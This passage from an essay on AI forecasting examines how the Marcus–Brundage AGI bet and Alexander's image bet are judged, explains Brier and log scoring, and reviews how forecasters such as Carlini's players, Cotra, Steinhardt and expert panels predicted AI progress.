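| Write brief biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations (invented facts) | Whether reliable sources support each statement | "Engaging", and the quality of a *New York Times* obituary |
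| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Time taken and puzzles solved | What counts as "the basics" |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs | Whether every cited case exists | "Cogent" and "persuasive" |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Length, and results on agreed tests | How hard the program must be |
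| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | How much people helped | Literary quality |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | How much people helped | Dramatic quality |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Whether the result is correct | How important it is |
| Convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Whether the computer accepts the proof | Whether the formal statement means the same as the original |

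Results are easiest to check for the proof task and hardest for the books and screenplays. A court would quickly find a made-up case in a legal brief, but two experienced lawyers could disagree about whether the brief was persuasive. The code task can be checked only after the panel has picked a program. One reader of Marcus and Brundage pointed out that a compiler is much harder to write than a copy of a newsletter website, even if both take 10,000 lines.

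The two men will agree on the judges, who will have "broad discretion" and can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. This helps with answers that no one could have written a rule for in advance. One reader asked how an AI should answer questions about a film with a confusing ending, such as whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. Marcus replied that "hard to say", with considerations on each side, would be a great answer. Another reader thought the film made the murder obvious, because the killer checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves, and wrote that an AI that missed this was certainly not AGI. The answer Marcus called great would fail by this reader's standard.

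Marcus and Brundage could reduce this risk by picking the judges now and asking them to grade a few answers separately. If one judge passes an answer and another fails it, they can discuss the standard before they know whom each verdict would help.

### The threshold of eight

Three of the tasks require prize-winning work: the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. These are also the tasks that depend most on opinion. Brundage needs AI to complete at least one of them, because if it fails all three, it can complete at most seven tasks, which is below the threshold, and Marcus wins.

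Scott Alexander thought these terms were too generous to Marcus, and wrote on his blog that Brundage "let Gary off too easily", as quoted in the wiki page *Miles Brundage*. He argued that Marcus's public statements suggest modern AI is mostly hype and does nothing like thinking, while the bet is about whether it will do Nobel-quality science. He worried that AI might make a discovery of that quality in 2026 but narrowly miss the Pulitzer, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists.

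That outcome is less likely than it sounds, because AI would also have to fail one of the seven other non-prize tasks. If it did all seven and made the discovery, Brundage would have eight and would win without any books or screenplays. Alexander's complaint about the mismatch is stronger. A win for Marcus would be good evidence against the claim that AI can match the best people at nearly everything by 2027, but only weak evidence that AI does nothing like thinking. In Marcus's defence, he and Brundage both wrote that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they did not say that anything less would be evidence of hype.

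Forecasters saw the same difference between the easier tasks and the whole list. In January 2025, those on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On related questions, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs. These questions have a later deadline than the bet, but forecasters evidently didn't expect the novel or the proofs to be the main obstacle.

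A separate payment for each task would have avoided much of this argument. With a single threshold, completing seven tasks counts as a loss, the same as completing none. If the two men had agreed on $1,000 per task, in either direction, the size of the payment would show how close the result was.

### The budget and the 20 papers

The panel has to decide what AI could do, as well as what it has done, because Marcus and Brundage didn't want a task to fail merely for lack of a company that had tried it. They ask whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, and suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. They don't allow a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks, but they do allow some tailoring.

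The cost limit prevents disputes over a system that someone spent a fortune building to do one thing, but the terms don't require anyone to pay for a test. Testing all ten tasks at the full budget would take $10 million and 100 person-weeks, in a bet with $22,000 of donations. If nobody runs a test, the judges have to guess what it would have shown. The rule needs a default, such as counting a task as failed unless someone demonstrates it, and it should let Brundage arrange a demonstration before the deadline.

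A dispute can improve a challenge's terms, as happened with the proof task. The original wording asked for "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. Litt raised concerns about this wording and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who first framed the challenge. A modern proof may cite results from dozens of earlier papers that nobody has converted into computer-checkable form. A system could translate every line of such a proof correctly and still fail, because the computer would have no checkable version of the results the proof cites.

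Under the amended rule, a proof qualifies only if it builds on theorems and definitions in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or if a limited number of extra pages would connect it to them. The system must correctly convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. This fixes the sample size and pass mark, but the limit on extra pages is given only as "N", to be announced later, and the rule doesn't specify who picks the papers. It would be fair to draw them at random from the qualifying papers in recent journals.

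### Judging "Pulitzer-caliber"

Prize committees can't simply settle the remaining tasks, because their judgements vary. In 2012 the Pulitzer Prize fiction jury named three finalists, and the board chose none of them. If the people who award the prize can't agree on a winner, a panel is unlikely to agree on which books are as good as prizewinners.

One reader of Marcus and Brundage proposed giving judges books they had never read and asking which ones AI had written. AI would pass if the judges grouped one of its books with the award-winning human ones. This is better than asking judges to assess a book they know a machine wrote. But it tests whether judges can identify the author, not whether the book is good, so a brilliant novel with a recognisable machine style would fail and a dull one that seemed human might pass.

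Asking the panel for a ranking would be better, because the two sides would no longer have to define "Pulitzer-caliber". Suppose the panel reads ten unpublished manuscripts, nine by former Pulitzer finalists and one by an AI, and ranks them without knowing that an AI wrote one. The AI passes if its book ranks in the top eight. If its book were as good as the others and the judges had no consistent preference among them, it would pass 80% of the time. The two sides could raise or lower this figure before the test.

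Another method is to judge the result by what people do instead of their opinions. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher forecasts when AI will do several work tasks "to my liking", and makes this subjective standard more concrete by defining it as good enough to use in practice. For an interactive web version of a complex economic model, the researcher gave a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. A similar rule for screenplays could require a major studio to buy one without knowing who wrote it. Studios sometimes buy bad screenplays, but a purchase is still useful evidence because they risk their own money.

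The word "discoveries" is harder to define, because "paradigm-shifting" and "Nobel-caliber" are different standards. In 2024 Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes him setting a much higher standard for AGI. He wants a system that can propose a breakthrough conjecture or a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, and he says that a result like AlphaFold's isn't enough. Marcus agrees with this definition.

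If the panel applies the stricter standard to the bet, no number of solved open problems would complete the task, however famous. If the panel goes by what the Nobel committee has actually rewarded, an important enough solution might. People did most of the work of building and applying AlphaFold, so it wouldn't meet the bet's condition of little or no human involvement. The panel should publish a few past discoveries that would have qualified and a few that would have narrowly missed, so both sides know which standard it is using.

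### "Approximately zero"

On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the ten tasks that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". This was a brief remark, and he didn't score the tasks individually. Brundage doesn't appear to have published a count. Taylor quotes Brundage's 2025 forecast of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, but that doesn't show how many of the tasks he thinks AI can already do.

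The published evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others:

- **Novels.** At the end of 2025, Taylor thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading comprehension task, but not four of the ten.
- **Video games.** Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. The next month, Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. Both games are old, and models have probably read guides to them. On the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. The best evidence on unfamiliar games came two months after Marcus's post, with GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup.
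- **Proofs.** Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in November, is one very long proof, not 20 out of 20.
- **Books and screenplays.** Here the evidence favours Marcus. In August, Cotra described AI agents' writing as poor enough that they might still be unable to write a publishable mathematics paper by the end of the year. A Pulitzer-calibre book would be much harder.

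No system in these results completed a task exactly as the bet defines it, so Marcus's count of "approximately zero" was defensible, but it was a poor guide to how close AI had come. The difference between his count and a more generous one depends mostly on how often a system has to succeed.

Marcus himself has distinguished between solving a task and solving it reliably. Taylor quotes his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, followed by his remark that he wouldn't be shocked if none were "reliably solved". His forecast therefore allowed for up to four tasks that AI could do, but not reliably. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he had made a similar allowance for his older lists, accepting that AI might complete some of the items by the end of 2025, though not all.

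Only the novel and code tasks contain the word "reliably", but five others imply it. A film summary must not invent events, an obituary must have no obvious hallucinations, and a legal brief must not cite an imaginary case. The system must also learn "almost any" new game and convert 20 out of 20 proofs. One reader of Marcus and Brundage noticed that the terms don't specify repeatability for most of these tasks, so a single brief without a made-up case might count as a pass.

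Suppose a system has the same success rate on all seven tasks. The average number it would pass depends heavily on whether the judges ask for one success or for 20 in a row:

| Success rate per attempt | Tasks passed, one attempt each | Tasks passed, 20 successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 6.9 | 5.7 |

At an 80% success rate, an enthusiast could say that the system does five or six of the tasks, and a sceptic could say that it does about zero. Real success rates differ from task to task, and nobody has measured them under the bet's conditions, so the table can't show the true count for September. But the bet's wording alone could explain a difference of five or six tasks.

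But even if the judges require only one success on each task, Brundage can't win with these seven tasks alone, because he needs eight.

There are good reasons for a strict standard. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI has always meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that success on well-known tasks doesn't establish it. Professional work also requires reliability, and a lawyer who invented a case in one brief out of ten would lose most clients. But the bet is about what is "technically feasible", which suggests that a task might count before a system is ready for everyday use. In the September post, Marcus also wrote that smart people can "(usually)" do the things machines still struggle with, so requiring a perfect score may be too strict.

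The two men could settle this by testing the AI and people who are good at the seven tasks on 20 new examples of each. The AI would pass a task if it did at least as well as the median person in that group. The rule for proofs already includes a sample of 20 and lacks only the human baseline.

### The image-generation bet

Scott Alexander's bet about AI pictures had far more concrete terms, but people still disputed the result. In June 2022, image generators often put the right objects in a picture but got the relationships between them wrong. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, a generator might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander bet that AI would overcome this problem by June 2025. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes the test as five complex prompts, and a generator had to depict at least three of them with every element correct.

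OpenAI's DALL-E 2 failed the test in 2022. That September, three months into a three-year bet, Alexander announced that he had won with pictures from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluation found that they weren't good enough. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also fell short in January 2024. Unconfirmed reports suggested that Imagen 3 might have passed by late 2024, and ChatGPT 4o clearly succeeded in June 2025.

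The early announcement would have done less harm if the terms had named an independent judge and required a verdict before anyone claimed victory. Alexander was the enthusiast in this bet, so he had the same conflict of interest as a sceptic who grades exams. The unconfirmed reports about Imagen 3 suggest that the terms should also count only pictures available to both sides.

Repeated testing also favours whoever bet on success. At least five systems were tested over the three years, and one pass was enough to win. If an evaluation has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an inadequate system, the chance of at least one false pass in five independent evaluations is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Such a bet should require a second evaluation, by different people, before a pass becomes final.

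Some readers objected to the 2025 result too. One pointed out that the deadline had been 1 June and that the attempts before then had failed. The terms should have specified whether a model only had to exist by the deadline or also had to be tested by then. Others noted that the prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Alexander answered that models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty. That is a good check, and the two sides could have included it in the bet by sealing five extra prompts in 2022 and opening them at the end.

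People also argued about single details. A basketball that was supposed to be red looked orange to some people, and one reader thought a picture in the style of stained glass had lines that real stained glass wouldn't have. That reader would have given the model four out of five instead of five, but Alexander needed only three to win, so this disagreement couldn't change the result.

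## Scoring forecasts: odds, probabilities and small samples

The stakes of a bet imply a rough forecast. If someone risks L dollars to win W dollars and has a probability p of winning, their expected gain is pW − (1 − p)L, which is zero when p = L / (L + W). This is the break-even probability, and anyone betting purely for money should accept only if they think their chance of winning is higher. At even odds it is 50%. Miles Brundage staked $20,000 against Gary Marcus's $2,000 that AI would manage at least eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, so his break-even probability was 20,000 / 22,000, or 90.9%.

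Marcus needed only a 9.1% chance of winning to break even on average. He could have thought that Brundage would probably win and still found the bet attractive, so readers can infer almost nothing about his own forecast from the odds. Marcus and Brundage added a note to their post saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

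We can infer less about Brundage from the odds too, because both men will donate in any case and only the choice of charity is at stake. Suppose Brundage thinks that a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 90% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing would cost him the equivalent of $2,000, and winning would gain him the equivalent of $200. The ratio is still 10 to 1 and the break-even probability 90.9%, but he has only a tenth as much at stake. If he thinks the two charities are equally good, he has nothing at stake and could accept the bet at any probability. The wish to make a point in public could easily outweigh such small sums.

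The length of a bet can also distort the odds. If Brundage had been betting for profit and had handed over his $20,000 at the start, he would have given up about $3,150 in interest over three years at 5%. That is more than the $2,000 he could win, so he should have refused the bet even if he was certain of winning.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. Someone who agreed with them and was betting for money would have risked at most about $410 taking Brundage's side to win Marcus's $2,000. At Brundage's actual stake, that person would have expected to lose about $16,000. The 83% is also easier to interpret than the bet's odds because the forecasters stated it directly as a probability.

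### The Brier score and the log score

A forecast between 0% and 100% is never strictly right or wrong, so judging it requires a scoring rule. The Brier score takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, and averages it over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some tournaments double these figures, so a constant 50% scores 0.5.

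The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, also averaged over the questions. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.69. Lower is better for both scores here, though Metaculus reverses the sign of the log score so that higher is better.

Both rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q. Their expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) shows that this equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when q = p. The expected log score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p, so this score is also lowest when the forecast is honest.

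Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Some natural rules aren't proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers one that awards points equal to the probability given to the correct outcome. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%. Under this rule, a forecaster who honestly says 17% gets 0.72 points on average, while one who says 5% gets 0.80 and one who says 0% gets even more. The rule therefore rewards forecasters for reporting mild opinions as certainties.

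The two proper rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, the move worsens the log score by 2.3 but the Brier score by less than 0.02. The Brier score on a question can never exceed 1, while someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad log score. The log score is a good choice when people say that AI will "never" do something, because it penalises them heavily if they are wrong, although a single careless answer can then decide a contest.

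Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast forecast five milestones. The sceptic gives each a 10% chance, the enthusiast gives each 70%, and three are met on time. The sceptic's Brier score is (3 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.49, and the enthusiast's is (3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49) / 5 = 0.25.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: 10% for each | 0.49 | 1.42 |
| 50% for each | 0.25 | 0.69 |
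| 60% for each | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Enthusiast: 70% for each | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 80% for the three that arrive, 20% for the other two | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The enthusiast easily beats the sceptic but does no better than someone who said 50% throughout, and slightly worse on the log score. The log scores also measure the strength of the evidence. If the milestones are independent, the probability of this exact set of results is 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 3.1%, under the enthusiast's forecasts. Under the sceptic's, it is 0.1³ × 0.9², or about 0.08%, which is 38 times lower. Under a constant 50% forecast, it is also about 3.1%. The results are therefore strong evidence against the sceptic's forecasts, but no evidence that the enthusiast knew more than someone who said 50% every time.

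Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The forecaster who said 60% each time was perfectly calibrated, since three out of five is 60%, but scored only a little better than the coin-tosser. The forecaster in the last row did far better by knowing which milestones would be reached. Good calibration prevents large losses, but an excellent score also requires telling likely events from unlikely ones.

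### Carlini's GPT-4 challenge

In August 2023, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini made *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), a game that scores people's predictions of what an existing model could do. Players read a question and give a probability that GPT-4, as it was at launch, answers it correctly. The first question is to name the capital of France. The rest include integration by parts, the best move in a chess position, Wordle, crossword clues and drawing the American flag.

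Carlini suspected that most people who speak confidently about the abilities and limits of language models don't know what current models can do. His game tests this more directly than a bet about 2029 would, because the answers already exist and players can't blame a bad score on an unexpected breakthrough.

The game uses the log score, where lower is better. At the end, players see how they compare with everyone else and whether they would have scored better by being less confident. On one player's results page, Carlini lists 28 questions with the other players' average score on each. The mean of those averages is about 1.40, about twice the 0.69 that anyone could get by leaving every answer at 50%. The other players averaged better than 0.69 on only two questions, the capital of France and integration by parts.

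A few extreme answers can produce averages this bad, so the typical player may have done better. If a third of the players give 99.9% to the wrong outcome, they alone add about 2.3 to the average, which is close to the worst figure on the page.

The page's own player was about 99.9% sure of the outcome on 13 of the questions, and was right on ten and wrong on three. Each miss added 6.9 to the player's total, and the three misses made up 60% of it. If the player had said 77% on those 13 questions, which is how often they were right, their average would have fallen from 1.23 to 0.74.

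Another player was more cautious, and Carlini's results page shows that they never gave the actual outcome less than about a 10% chance. They favoured the right outcome on 14 of the 28 questions, one fewer than the bolder player, but had a much better average score of 0.85. Answering 50% to every question would still have scored better. On average, this player was 74% confident in the side they favoured, but they were right only half the time.

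The challenge is good evidence that many people were too sure of what GPT-4 could do, but it probably exaggerates the problem. Carlini invited players to send in questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses", and he may have chosen his own questions for the same reason. If so, players who were well calibrated about ordinary questions would look overconfident on his. A random sample of questions that people had asked GPT-4 would have been a fairer test of calibration.

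### Five predictions at 80%

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published five tasks that she thought AI probably would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave each about an 80% chance and expected to get four of the five right, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence:

- match an ordinary ten-year-old at *Pokémon* or another video game of about the same difficulty;
- organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests;
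- make a coherent four-minute video with at least two characters from a one-paragraph prompt;
- make a visual novel, a simple game in which the player chooses how the story goes, with at least two hours of play;
- solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

If five independent predictions each have an 80% chance of coming true, all five come true with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and exactly four with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41%. At least four therefore come true 74% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer right about one time in four.

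But AI milestones probably aren't independent. A better base model could help with the party, the game and the mathematics, and a shortage of computing power could delay all three. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a fast year, in which each milestone has a 90% chance of being reached, and a 25% chance of a slow year, in which each has a 50% chance. The overall probability for each milestone is still 80%.

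| Milestones reached | Independent | Fast or slow year | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 33% | 45% | 80% |
| Four | 41% | 29% | 0% |
| Three | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| Two or fewer | 6% | 13% | 20% |
| At least four | 74% | 74% | 80% |

The expected number is four in every column, and the chance of at least four hardly changes between the first two. Correlation mainly makes extreme results more common. If Cotra had got only two right, a critic who assumed independence would have calculated that a calibrated forecaster does this badly 6% of the time. With fast and slow years the figure is 13%, so the result would be weaker evidence that she was overconfident. A perfect score is also weaker evidence of skill, because one fast year could have produced it.

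Cotra's August review in Planned Obsolescence suggests some correlation between milestones. Milestones across all her categories seemed to be arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on track, so the correlation wasn't perfect.

By then, AI had beaten *Pokémon*, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at the Olympiad. Cotra thought the visual novel was probably achievable with good software around the model, and that the video would probably follow by December. She was unsure about the party. If the other four predictions come true, her Brier score will be 0.04 counting the party as a success and 0.16 counting it as a failure. With only five predictions, one ambiguous result can affect the score more than a difference in forecasting skill.

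An early review also favours anyone who gave high probabilities. AI can reach a milestone before the December deadline, but no one can confirm a miss until then, so the only results certain in August were successes. Metaculus has to correct for the same problem on questions such as whether a new person will land on the moon before 2030. Only a "yes" can come early, so forecasters could otherwise gain by starting too high and lowering their forecasts near the deadline. Metaculus prevents this by counting the time between an early result and the planned closing date as zeros in the average score.

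Cotra also listed five harder tasks at about 20% each, including organising a wedding for 100 guests and making a short film good enough for a festival. These make the list a fairer test of her judgement, because in an unusually fast year her 80% forecasts score well and her 20% forecasts score badly, which partly cancels out. The ten forecasts are not independent, though. A system that can make a ten-minute festival film can almost certainly make a coherent four-minute video, and Cotra later decided that she had set those two thresholds too close together.

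### Forecasting a benchmark score

Many AI forecasts are about a number instead of a yes-or-no event. For example, the evaluation group METR estimates models' time horizons. A model with a 4-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a programming task that takes a human expert 4 hours. In January, the longest published time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, she thought that forecast was clearly too conservative.

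A forecast like this is a probability distribution, and a simple way to judge it is to check the percentile at which the result lands. If the result lands at the 90th percentile, the forecaster had given a 90% chance to that result or a lower one. If a forecaster is calibrated, results should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with about one in ten above the 90th and one in ten below the 10th. If most of them land above the 90th, the forecaster keeps underestimating progress.

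Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, made two forecasts of this kind in July 2022, for the highest scores that any system would have by 30 June 2023 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, the large multiple-choice benchmark. The MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU.

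Both results fell well inside Steinhardt's central 80% range, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Two results would both fall inside such a range 64% of the time for a calibrated forecaster, but 25% of the time for someone whose "80%" ranges contained the truth only half the time. Steinhardt's two results multiply the odds that he was calibrated, rather than overconfident in this way, by about 2.6. This is modest evidence, and he himself pointed out that he had only two data points.

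Judging forecasts by percentiles alone would also reward vagueness. If someone had considered every score from 0% to 100% equally likely, the results would have landed at about the 70th and 86th percentiles of their forecast, both inside the central 80%. The log score corrects for this by using the probability density at the result, which is the probability the forecaster gave to each percentage point there. A forecast spread evenly over all 100 points has a density of 0.01 and a log score of 4.6. A forecast spread evenly from 60% to 80% has a density of 0.05 in that range and gets a better log score, 3.0, if the result falls there, as the MATH record did. If the result falls outside the range, the density is zero and the score is infinitely bad, so Metaculus adds a small amount of density everywhere.

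Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points on MATH, and the record rose by 18. He guessed afterwards that about eight of those points came from training GPT-4 to write solutions step by step. He had expected step-by-step reasoning to help, but probably through better prompts, and he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. He called his reasoning "good but not great". This check is useful when there are few results, because a forecaster who reaches an accurate number through a mistaken argument is less likely to be accurate again.

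The percentile also depends on the resolution criteria. Within weeks of the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool for writing and running programs. Some readers thought this shouldn't count towards later forecasts, because a program can try 1,000 possible answers and human contestants aren't allowed to use calculators. Others saw nothing in the published question that ruled it out. Whether to count the tool-assisted score made a difference of almost 15 points.

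Carlini (2024) argued in *You should forecast the future of AI* that people prefer claims such as "AIs can never reason" because nobody can refute them. In late 2024, he published about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. For half of them, he asked readers for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Such ranges can sometimes reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answer.

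One question asked what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI would beat. According to *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025), readers gave 90% ranges so narrow and so different that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it was. If the ranges had been calibrated, nine in ten would have contained the answer on average. Carlini found similar overconfidence on the other questions. Any reader could have avoided overconfidence on this question by answering "0 to 100", but that forecast would have been useless.

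Some groups do better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports what share of participants' 80% ranges contained the result for each of seven questions. The share ranged from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for a coding benchmark, and averaged about 77%. That is close to the target of 80%, but giving a range was optional, and the minority who did so may have thought more carefully about their uncertainty.

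### How many questions it takes

A good forecaster can lose to a worse one by luck, and the number of questions needed to make this unlikely depends mostly on how far apart their forecasts are. The table shows roughly how many questions are needed for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. It assumes that the questions are independent, that each forecaster gives the same probability for every question, and that the better forecaster's probability is exactly right.

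| Sceptic's forecast | Enthusiast's forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 7 |
| 40% | 70% | 30 |
| 60% | 70% | 260 |

Ten milestones can settle a very wide disagreement between two forecasters, but they are nearly useless when the forecasters' probabilities differ by only ten percentage points. A question to which both give 95% adds nothing to the comparison.

Aldous simulated a more realistic contest over 100 questions of varying difficulty. A forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points had only a 78% chance of beating one who was typically off by 15 points, and a 92% chance of beating one who was typically off by 20.

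Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a similar simulation, in which one forecaster always knew the true probability and the other was off by 6.5 points on average. With 50 questions, the worse forecaster still won 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions, the difference was statistically significant less than half the time. One reader objected that the top forecasters in a real tournament had larger gaps between their scores, so the simulation may have assumed unrealistically small differences in skill. But part of the gap between real scores is luck, so that gap overstates the difference in skill.

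Picking the best of many forecasters is harder than comparing two. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The most accurate contestants gave nearly identical forecasts, so their scores were nearly identical too. Among the many slightly less accurate contestants, a few had errors that happened to move their forecasts closer to the outcomes. When Aldous assumed that everyone was off by at least 15 percentage points, the more accurate contestants won more often. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes.

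The problem is worst with a single question. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes the top performers on individual questions as invariably overconfident people who said 0% or 100% on the first day and got lucky. A prize for the best score alone encourages such forecasts, because exaggerating may improve a contestant's chance of coming first. The commentator who made the boldest correct prediction about AI in a given year may therefore forecast poorly the next year.

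Real tournaments have the same difficulty separating forecasters. In late 2024, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the best AI forecasting system on 122 questions. The professionals did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.079). Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the average scores of the ten best AI systems in the spring 2026 tournament ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, each with a confidence interval about 8.5 points wide. Even with 297 scored questions, much of the order among the top ten could still have been luck.

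Brier scores from different sets of questions also can't be compared directly, because some sets are harder. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 language models 334 questions about news events. The best model, o3, had a Brier score of 0.135, with a standard error of about 0.01. With the same variation between questions, the standard error on a list of five would be about 0.08. A score of 0.25 on such a list could come from a forecaster whose long-run average is anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.4.

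Correlation reduces the useful number of questions further. If every pair of n milestones has the same correlation r, the share that arrive varies as much as it would with n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent milestones. In the example of fast and slow years, r is about 0.19, so 10 milestones count as 3.7 independent ones and 100 count as only 5.1. The equivalent number never exceeds 5.3, however many milestones the organisers add, because all of them depend on whether that one year is fast or slow.

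The same applies to benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on the five benchmarks in its analysis are correlated, perhaps because all five partly measure general capability. In forecasting those benchmarks, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected this later, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39).

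Metaculus gives closely related questions less weight in its tournaments, which stops one event from counting several times but can't add information that the questions lack. A test of whether a sceptic or an enthusiast forecasts better is more useful if it asks ten questions a year for five years rather than 50 about a single year, and if it includes subjects that don't all depend on the same new models.

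## How sceptics and enthusiasts have done since 2022

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but most of the boldest public predictions have not come true on time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they had overestimated progress only slightly.

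Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he chose which forecasts to compare and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also scored five formal forecasts of his own. Three results fell within his ranges, and two were far above them.

### Forecasts of test scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

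| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, this set of outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The experts' true advantage is smaller, because all four depended on the same improvement in language models.

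These people expected too much progress in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which are easy to predict that way.

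The Institute has since set up a monthly panel of 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first forecasts, including some for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI funded. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the record score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

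A correction to the benchmark explains part of that jump. In June 2026 its maintainers fixed or removed 42% of the problems because they contained errors, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records. In the main set, this affected 128 of 300 problems. If all 128 had wrong answers in the key, a perfect model could have scored only 57% before the correction. The errors don't excuse the low forecasts, though, because the forecasters didn't know about them and presumably assumed a perfect model would score 100%.

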